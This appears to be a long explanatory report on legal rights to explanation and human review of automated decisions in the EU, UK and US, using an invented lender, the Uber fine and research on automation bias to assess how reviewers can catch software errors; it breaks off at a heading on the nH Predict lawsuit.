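The GDPR right in Article 15(1)(h) covers decisions that software alone makes. If a loan officer considers the score before refusing a loan, the lender may owe the applicant nothing under that article. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant to fill this gap. It applies when an operator bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, even if a human makes the decision. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly serious way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the operator for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.

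It is less clear when the right starts. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the changes have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The rules for systems in the listed high-risk areas now apply from 2 December 2027 (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), while most of the Act's other provisions kept their start date of 2 August 2026 (InfoCom, *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act*, 2026). Article 86 is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the one on high-risk systems, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The right should certainly apply from 2 December 2027. Before then, an operator who refuses to explain is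 relying on an argument that no court has settled.

### The reasons US lenders must give

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a machine decided. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. The regulation makes no exception for complex models, and a lender cannot comply by saying only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

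Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short.

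The commentary also allows different methods of picking the principal reasons, and they can give different answers. Suppose a scorecard requires 80 points, and an applicant gets 20 for income, 25 for debt and 10 for the age of their bank account, a total of 55. One method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. If they average 24, 40 and 18, the applicant's biggest shortfall is in debt, at 15 points. Another compares the applicant with everyone who applied. If they average 45, 42 and 22, the biggest shortfall is in income, at 25 points. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore give the same person different principal reasons, and both would comply. The first comparison is more useful to someone who wants to pass next time.

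| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Serious decisions that software alone makes | Serious decisions based on a listed high-risk system, including those a human makes | All refusals of credit |
| What the operator must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
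| Does the person have to ask? | Yes | Yes | Only if the lender chooses to offer reasons on request |
| Deadline | One month, or up to three for complex requests | None stated | 30 days after a complete application, or after the request for reasons |

US law requires the narrowest explanation, but it reaches people who would never think to ask for one. When a lender relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also makes it name the agency and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy, which is how many people would discover that their file had been merged with someone else's. European lenders could voluntarily do the same by including the explanation in the refusal.

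### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR that affect automated decisions. The European Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The changes are still under negotiation, so the present Article 22 remains in force. A separate proposal on the AI Act became law in July 2026.

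The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which operators may make them. The three exceptions would stay, but the one for contracts would become easier to use. A loan applicant can currently argue that automation is not necessary for the contract because a loan officer could have decided. That argument would fail under the Commission's wording.

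Governments in the Council of the EU, which negotiates the law with the Parliament, resisted the new structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the structure's apparent removal from the Council's text in March. In April the country chairing the talks presented a compromise, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It kept the prohibition with limited exemptions, and kept a version of the easier contract test as a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation. In June the next chair's note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), left both unchanged.

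The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Neither the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists a change to Article 22 among its main points. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions will follow.

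Even the Commission's version would have kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, because it rewrote only the first two paragraphs of Article 22. Its proposal to let operators refuse access requests from people who use the right for purposes other than protecting their data might have done more damage to explanations. An applicant who asks for an explanation in order to overturn a rejection could easily be turned away on that ground, although the Court of Justice regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of asking. Under the Council's October position, as Lewis Silkin describes it, the operator would have to demonstrate an "abusive intention", for example by showing that someone sent many near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

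### Two refusal notices

Suppose that the invented lender refuses the applicant from the earlier example, whose risk of default the model put at 30%. The lender might send this notice:

> Thank you for your application. Our automated system considered your income, existing commitments, credit history and other relevant factors. Unfortunately, you do not meet our lending criteria at this time. For security and commercial reasons, we cannot share details of our assessment. You are welcome to apply again.

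It could instead send this one:

> On 3 March we refused your application for a loan of €10,000. Software made the decision, and no member of staff looked at your file. The software estimated a 30% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse applications above 20%. It used these facts: take-home pay of €1,900 a month (your January payslip); other debts of €14,000 (credit register, 1 March); no missed payments in three years (credit register); current account open for six years (your bank); and two years in your present job (your application form). Your debts and your pay led to the refusal. On 3 March we would have approved the loan if your debts had been €8,000 or less, or if your pay had been €2,800 or more, with everything else the same. We cannot promise the same result later, because we update the software and your other details may change. If a fact is wrong or we should know something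 else, you can write to us by 3 April, and a member of staff with the power to approve the loan will reassess your application from the start. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

The useless notice would be just as true if the lender sent it to any of the other 29,999 people it refused. The adequate notice would be wrong for almost all of them, so its recipient can find a mistake in it. An applicant who owes only €4,000 will see at once which figure to dispute and where it came from.

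A reviewer, an authority or a court can also test the claims about debt and pay. The adequate notice reveals two approval points for one applicant, which is little help to a competitor. The useless notice would also fail in the United States, because Regulation B does not accept reasons like "you do not meet our lending criteria".

### How an accurate notice can still mislead

An accurate reason for a refusal may still be bad advice. If the lender wrote only "your debts were too high", the applicant might pay off €4,000 and apply again. The model might put the risk at 23% with the remaining €10,000 of debt, and the lender would refuse again. If the lender listed both debt and pay without figures, the applicant might think both had to change when changing either would be enough.

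Even exact figures can mislead an applicant who cannot change one thing and leave the rest alone. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that a model's inputs do not correspond exactly to things people can do. This applicant will probably need a new job to earn €2,800 a month, and the model also counts time in the present job. If a recent start adds three percentage points, the risk is 22% instead of 19%, and the applicant is refused again after doing what the notice suggested. The lender can catch this by testing a new job at €2,800 as well as the higher income alone.

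Time causes a similar problem. Paying off €6,000 at €250 a month takes two years. If the lender lowers its limit from 20% to 18% in that time, a risk of 19% no longer qualifies. The warning in the notice is accurate but does not help someone who has already spent the money. A lender could do better by offering a free check before the applicant commits to a plan, or by honouring the stated figures for a fixed period.

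The words "or less" also need checking. In a simple scorecard, less debt never hurts an applicant's chances. A complex model can approve the applicant at €8,000 of debt but refuse at €7,000, so the lender has to test the whole range before it writes that sentence. Testing every €500 from zero to €8,000 takes 17 runs, which is trivial for a credit model.

The most serious omission concerns factors the applicant cannot change. Suppose the model also uses the postcode, and the same application from another district would score 18% and get the loan. A notice limited to debt and pay would be accurate but would leave this out. Designers of notices often prefer to mention only what people can act on, which is sensible as advice but hides the most important grounds for a challenge. The lender should therefore test both the factors applicants can change and those they cannot, and report both results.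 If it does not want to tell applicants that a different address would have got them the loan, it should remove the postcode from the model and check that no other input stands in for it.

Even an honest notice does little to help the 2,000 people a year whose accurate data the model weighed badly, because on the figures above only about 100 of them would ask for a review.

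## Checking decisions before they take effect

The lender can reach those 2,000 people through prior review, in which someone checks every refusal before it goes out, whether or not the applicant asks. To correct mistakes, the reviewer needs to know what the system's output means and where it tends to go wrong. The reviewer also needs other evidence, time to read it, and the authority to overturn the refusal. If any of these is missing, the software's refusal goes out unchanged, even though a person has approved it.

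Time is the easiest of them to lose. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors had medical training and could have approved the claims, but nobody can read a file in 1.2 seconds. At that speed, one person could review the invented lender's 30,000 refusals in ten hours. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account.

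### The fine against Uber

In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions about drivers in which no human took part. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, but the case began in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, a human rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

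From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers when it detected signs of fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Drivers cannot earn money through Uber while their accounts are blocked, so the authority treated even the temporary suspensions as decisions with a significant effect, which the GDPR does not normally let software make alone.

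According to the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026), Uber said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The authority found that Uber had done so for some drivers with low ratings. DutchNews.nl (2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did. Uber said it would appeal and called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

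That number leaves out every driver whom the software suspended over suspected fraud. It also weakens Uber's position, because checking 126 cases at an hour each would have taken one employee only about three weeks of the year. The employee could have checked suspected detours against road closures and messages between driver and passenger. For low ratings, the employee could have read the comments to see whether passengers were complaining about the driving or the driver's accent.

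### What the law requires of a reviewer

Uber had no reviewer in these cases, so the authority did not need to decide how much a reviewer must do. California has a test for this. Its privacy agency, the CPPA, regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing, jobs, education and healthcare. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

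These rules do not apply if a business's process has "human involvement", which requires all of three things. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes them, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A loan officer who understands the score and can overrule it, but sees nothing else, does not meet the second requirement. A trainee who reads the whole file but needs a manager's permission to approve the loan does not meet the third.

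The test sets no minimum time. A regulator could argue that someone with 20 seconds per file cannot analyse anything, but a business that wants to cut corners will notice that the rules give no figure. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a note from another law firm, says that a business covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the technology, usually let them opt out, and explain in plain language how the system works if they ask. Businesses have a good reason to try to pass the test, because those that do have none of these duties under these rules.

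The CPPA also relaxed its own draft. Faegre Drinker reports that in May 2025, after broad criticism, the agency narrowed the range of activities the rules would cover. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency also deleted from its risk assessment section wording about evaluating the need for human involvement. Lenders may need to check how far the rules apply to them, because California's privacy act exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law.

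Employers in California will face a more demanding duty under SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the law's text (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other supporting information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output if it can't corroborate it or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

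Under SB 947, the software's output stands only if the reviewer finds support for it. Most review processes instead accept the output unless the reviewer objects, so a tired reviewer lets errors through.

However, the data that went into the output can count as support for it. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for slow picking. The reviewer opens the scanner log that the software used, finds the same slow times and confirms the dismissal, although the scanner was faulty that week. The supervisor could have told the reviewer about the fault. For the duty to be useful, an employer should require reviewers to check at least one source that the system did not use.

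The law does not define "primarily relies" (National Law Review, 2026). Employers who keep poor records are unlikely to benefit much from this, because once someone has shown that an automated system contributed to a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. The penalty is $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also sue for more. Drivers like Uber's would probably gain nothing. Earlier versions of the bill covered the "deactivation" of workers, but the final duties concern the discipline and termination of employees, and California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors.

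*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

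Automation bias is hard for providers to reduce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's focus on providers because the bias also arises from the context in which people work. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the operator decides how many files staff handle each day. The Act does, however, also require operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

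| | California's rules on automated decisions | SB 947 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output | No requirement | Overseer can understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Other evidence | Reviewer analyses any other relevant information | Data behind the output, or other supporting information | No requirement |
| Time | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
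| Authority | Reviewer can make or change the decision | Employer may not use an output that the reviewer rejects | Overseer can disregard, override or reverse the output |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring |

For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set these dates, applies the rules to older systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that installs a model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore keep using it without ever meeting Article 14. Whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change will matter a great deal to such a lender.

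### How well reviewers catch errors

All of these laws depend on reviewers being able to do the job once they have the means. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents on human oversight. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The others emphasise the official's freedom to depart from the algorithm, or require human input to be meaningful. Green concludes from published research into how people use algorithms that people are largely unable to do what such policies expect. Green argues that oversight rules then do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame to the official who approved its output.

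Green found the 41 documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, so they are not a representative sample. The study did not test any of the reviewers these policies put in place, and its conclusion about people's abilities depends on the quality of the experiments behind it.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the most realistic experiments on human oversight of AI. It recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a generic system that discriminated, others from a system programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers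 saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

These decisions were simulated, so no one lost a loan because of a mistake. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but a banker who reads one application at a time would still miss a pattern across many, so the result probably holds in practice.

A 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues found the same weakness in hiring. The 528 participants chose between candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. They picked candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations could affect choices even when participants considered them poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely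 to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, a modest gain compared with the AI's influence.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

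Awareness of automation bias does not remove it, which matters for the wording of Article 14. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases with the help of a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the group with unaltered recommendations. The trial was small and had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it does not establish how much the training helped, but it does show that a good deal of automation bias remained afterwards.

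Prior review can still be useful. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

The invented lender can find out which case it is in before it hires anyone. It can give staff a few hundred old files without the scores, have a senior panel settle the right answer in each, and compare the staff's errors with the model's. If the staff make more errors, having them check every file would probably add wrong decisions, and they should concentrate on the kinds of file where they do better than the model. Green similarly wants public agencies to give evidence that their proposed oversight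 works, in a written justification that the public can review, and to get approval before using the algorithm.

### Whether an explanation helps the reviewer

Experiments give only limited support for showing reviewers why a system reached its result, although the EDPS recommends that systems offer a clear rationale and a confidence score. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answer law school admission questions, with an AI's advice. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on the performance of people working with AI.

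Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published five studies in 2023 in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Participants seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the effort of agreeing.

When a model refuses a loan, the lender should show reviewers the facts the model used, with their sources, next to the applicant's documents. A reviewer can then compare "other debts of €14,000 (credit register, 1 March)" with the settlement letter in the file. Figures such as "income 11, debt 9" give the reviewer nothing to check and make the refusal look carefully reasoned. It is also useful to show the results of rerunning the model with details such as the postcode changed, because reviewers can't tell from the file whether the same application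 from another postcode would have succeeded.

### Designing the check

The most important design choice is whether the reviewer judges the case before seeing the AI's output. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 participants. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than participants who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some. Participants also disliked the designs that worked best, so an operator should expect complaints from its reviewers and not take them as proof that the design is bad.

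Reviewers who are meant to judge a case before seeing the software's decision can easily learn that decision in other ways. If the queue contains only refusals, they know the decision before opening the file. The lender has to mix in applications that the model approved, and remove the score and any colour coding from the screen. The method also works only if a person can reach an answer from the file, so it suits loan applications but not fraud predictions.

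Planted wrong cases also help because people stop looking for things they rarely find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a visual search task. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Searching an image is very different from reading a loan file, but airport security staff face a similar problem, and some X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons to keep them alert. The lender could take applications that a senior panel has judged sound, attach a false refusal and put a couple into each reviewer's daily queue, which would add about 5% to the work. The planted cases should vary, since a reviewer who sees only merged files will learn to look only for those, and they must never generate a real letter. The lender can also use them to measure what share of errors each reviewer catches.

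Research on monitoring machines supports limits on caseload. In a 1993 flight simulation, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed failures of an automated system well when watching it was their only task, but badly when they had to do other tasks at the same time. This suggests reviewers should have time in which they do nothing else. The study doesn't establish whether a lender should assign 15 files a day or 40, but the lender can test this by varying the number and counting how many planted cases reviewers catch.

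Disagreeing should also take no more effort than agreeing. In 2025, Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged became more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Many offices ask for a written justification only when a reviewer overrules the system, which also makes disagreeing more work. It would be better to ask for a two-sentence justification on every file or on none.

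The EDPS notes that staff with formal authority to override a system may hesitate to use it for fear of what happens if the system turns out to have been right. In lending, this fear is well founded. When a reviewer approves a loan against the model's advice and the borrower defaults, the bad loan can be traced to the reviewer, whereas nobody learns that a wrongly refused applicant would have repaid. A lender can reduce the pressure by judging reviewers on the default rate across all the loans they approved against the model's advice, and never on a single loan.

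The EDPS also suggests that operators who inherit a process without these features start by presuming that the system is acting autonomously if reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. They should then build safeguards suited to an autonomous system.

### What prior review costs and catches

At 10 minutes each, checking all of the invented lender's 30,000 refusals takes 5,000 hours, or the work of slightly more than three full-time employees at 1,600 hours a year. Three reviewers would each get about 40 files every working day, four of them wrong refusals. If they catch 20% of the errors, they correct 600 of the 3,000 wrong refusals and send out the other 2,400. Each correction takes more than eight hours of work. At €40 an hour, the checks cost €200,000 in total, or €333 for each corrected refusal and €2 for each application the lender receives.

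Reviewers also approve some people they should refuse. If they approve only 2% of the 27,000 people whom the model rightly refused, the lender makes 540 loans that its own criteria rule out, and nearly half of all the reviewers' changes are errors.

The lender could use the hours differently. Suppose half of the wrong refusals are among the 6,000 applicants who came closest to the limit. Reviewers could read all of their files, plus a random 4,000 of the remaining 24,000, and judge each one before seeing the score. Suppose this takes 30 minutes a file and raises the share of errors they catch to 50%.

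| Plan | Files | Hours | Wrong refusals among them | Share caught | Corrected | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal, 10 minutes, score visible | 30,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 20% | 600 | 8.3 |
| Every refusal, 30 minutes, judged first | 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 | 10 |
| Selected refusals, 30 minutes, judged first | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,750 | 50% | 875 | 5.7 |

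With the same 5,000 hours, the selective plan corrects 275 more refusals than the quick check of everything. The 50% catch rate is a guess, but the selective plan still corrects more as long as reviewers catch more than about 34% of errors. Mixing in 2,500 approvals, so that reviewers can't guess the model's answer, would add 1,250 hours and raise the time per correction to about seven hours.

The selective plan also has a drawback, because it can miss data errors. If the lender merges an applicant's file with a bankrupt stranger's, the applicant may score 90%, far from the limit, and have only a one-in-six chance that anyone reads the application. The random sample keeps that chance above zero, and the lender could draw more of the sample from applications with signs of a data error, such as two dates of birth.

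Reading every case can also leave applicants with fewer rights. If the quick check counts as real human judgement, the 2,400 people whose wrong refusals it misses may lose their GDPR right to an explanation and, in California, their rights to notice and explanation. They would still be wrongly refused, as they were before the lender hired its three reviewers, and would have less information with which to contest the decision. A lender that introduces prior review should therefore keep sending full reasons and offering a new review on request, even where the law no longer obliges it to.

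## Reviewing a decision when the person asks

Someone who asks for a review can add information missing from their file, which they cannot do when the check takes place before the refusal. An applicant can send a settlement letter that never reached the credit register, or explain that a gap in earnings was parental leave. But the review happens only if the person asks for it, and most people never do.

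### From the notice to the reviewer

The operator should state in the refusal that the person can ask for a review, how and by when to ask, and who will carry it out. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises operators who announce decisions on a web page to put a link or clear contact details there, so that people can reach a member of staff who can intervene. It also warns that poor explanations lead to needless requests, since people who can't see the reason for a decision may challenge it just in case. The ICO's guidance predates a 2025 change in UK law, but the practical advice still holds.

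A person should be able to ask for a review by letter, phone or web form without making a legal argument. Saying "I think this is wrong" is enough. If the refusal did not list the facts the software used, staff should send them when they receive the request and give the person a few weeks to collect evidence. They should also log what arrives and when, because a court may later want to know what the reviewer had seen.

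The operator then has to decide whether its decision stands during the review. If a benefits office wrongly cuts a payment by €200 a week and the review takes three weeks, the claimant is €600 short and may miss the rent. If the office keeps paying during the review and the cut was right, it is owed €600 and will probably recover some of it. The US Supreme Court weighed the two sides similarly in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which requires a hearing before a state stops welfare payments. A lender can't sensibly pay out a disputed loan, but it can keep the application open at the interest rate it first quoted.

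The reviewer should have had no part in the refusal. If someone checked the refusal before it went out, a different person should take the request. Even when software alone refused the loan, the manager who bought the model or set the 20% limit may well feel defensive about it. The ICO wants a reviewer with the authority and ability to change the decision, which rules out a call centre that can only read out the original reasons. It also wants the reviewer to assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has sent in.

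### A fresh decision or a second run

The easiest way to respond to a request for review is to run the model again. This works when a fact was wrong. If an applicant proves that they owe €4,000 rather than €14,000, staff can correct the figure and rerun the model, and an approval resolves the request within minutes. If the facts were right, most models will return the same refusal. A language model might return an approval, but that would only show that its output is unstable.

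Factual mistakes caused 1,000 of the hypothetical lender's 3,000 wrong refusals, and rerunning the model on corrected data could fix most of those. Rerunning it would not fix the other 2,000, because their data was already accurate and the model would weigh it the same way.

In a fresh decision, the reviewer applies the lender's own criteria to the applicant's circumstances, including the new evidence, and writes down a result before looking at the score. The ICO tells operators to expect that many challenges to machine-learning decisions could succeed. The person may differ from the people in the training data, such as a ski instructor who earns a year's pay in five months. The challenge may also expose a poor assumption in the design. If the developers sorted ages into bands such as 20 to 39, a single birthday could change the result. So the reviewer should ask how this applicant differs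 from a typical one, and whether the difference has anything to do with repaying a loan.

The ICO also warns that a system too complex to explain may be too complex to contest or review. The file in a fraud case does not show whether the fraud score is right, but a reviewer can still check whether any other evidence supports the action and cancel it if none does.

The reply should address the point the person raised. For example, "We accept that you repaid the car loan in January, but your new contract ends in May, before the first repayment is due" shows the applicant that someone read the evidence, and gives them something specific to dispute. "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands" does neither, since a reviewer could truthfully write it after barely looking at the file.

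Last, the operator should look for other people with the same problem. If an applicant wins a review with a settlement letter because the credit register takes two months to record repaid debts, the operator should check every refused applicant who cleared a debt in the two months before applying. The ICO requires operators to record who asked for human intervention or contested a decision, and whether the decision changed as a result. Operators who keep changing decisions should consider how to amend the system, and suspend it if necessary when mistakes are serious or frequent. Looking for others affected can correct more decisions than the reviews themselves. If a lender corrected 210 refusals on request, and one in ten of those revealed a fault that had affected 30 other people, it could correct another 630.

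### Four versions of the right

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention and the right to contest a decision made by software alone, but it leaves almost every step above to the operator. It does not require a reviewer who is new to the case, a suspension, or a search for similar errors.

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. They let operators automate serious decisions in more circumstances, but operators must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the result. The ICO describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in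 Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*.

Unlike a prohibition, a right to challenge a decision protects only the people who use it. The UK change therefore makes the quality of reviews more important. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that operators implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is the most demanding of the four laws, though it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. It applies to decisions that software supports as well as those it makes alone, and only a human may suspend or close an account. Workers can discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision with a contact person the platform designates. They can also ask for a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the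 decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't, and take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including changing the system if necessary. Drivers like those in the Uber case would have had much stronger rights under the directive. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, which determines what a worker can demand from a platform.

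The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare and essential public services, even if a human makes the final decision. Operators must give notice before using such a system, but a prominent public notice or link is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to get more information, correct personal data and request a review. They don't have to give the reasons for the decision, so a person may not learn which fact counted against them.

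The Colorado act has the best definition of a reviewer. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". They must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. But the operator has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act does not define.

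For the invented lender, 3,000 reviews of 30 minutes at €40 an hour would cost €60,000, or 60 cents per application, which would be hard to call unreasonable. An employer might have a better argument that reviews are unreasonable. If it rejects 200,000 job applicants by software and 5% ask for a review, it would have to do 10,000 reviews for jobs it has already filled. Even at 10 minutes each, they would take one person about a year.

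| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | UK act of 2025 | Platform Work Directive | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Serious decisions by software alone, under the contract or consent exception | Serious decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Decisions about platform workers that software makes or supports | Decisions in listed areas that software materially influences |
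| Limit on the review | None stated | None stated | None stated | "Commercially reasonable" |
| Time for a reply | One month, or up to three for complex requests | One month, or up to three for complex requests | Two weeks | None stated |
| Who can enforce it | Data protection authorities and courts | ICO and courts | National authorities and courts | Attorney general only |

Colorado's law also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, and most of it does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy act, which include health insurers. Someone whose account is frozen over suspected fraud, or whose insurer refuses an operation, therefore has no right to a review under the law.

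Enforcement is uncertain too. The attorney general must usually give an operator 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. A federal court has also temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the act, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The plaintiff has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to file that request, and the state was still writing those rules in November. For at least the first weeks of 2027, and perhaps for months, people in Colorado will probably have a right to review that nobody can enforce. California instead exempts businesses from some duties to offer an opt-out if they provide a qualifying human appeal.

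### How few people ask

The largest set of figures on such requests comes from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people. Insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. In 2024 they fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 refusals, or 9% of the total. About 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. If just one in five of those was wrong, more than 700,000 wrong refusals stood.

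In 2025, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Insurers did not have to publish how many refusals people appealed, so 11.5% is still the latest appeal rate. The two analyses cover different insurers and requests, so the fall in the reversal rate from 81% to 67% may not be real.

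These figures measure how often people challenge an insurer's refusals, without separating those made by software from those made by staff. Hospitals and nursing homes can also appeal for patients and have a financial reason to do so, while loan applicants have no such help. So a lender should probably expect fewer than 11.5% of refused applicants to ask for a review.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

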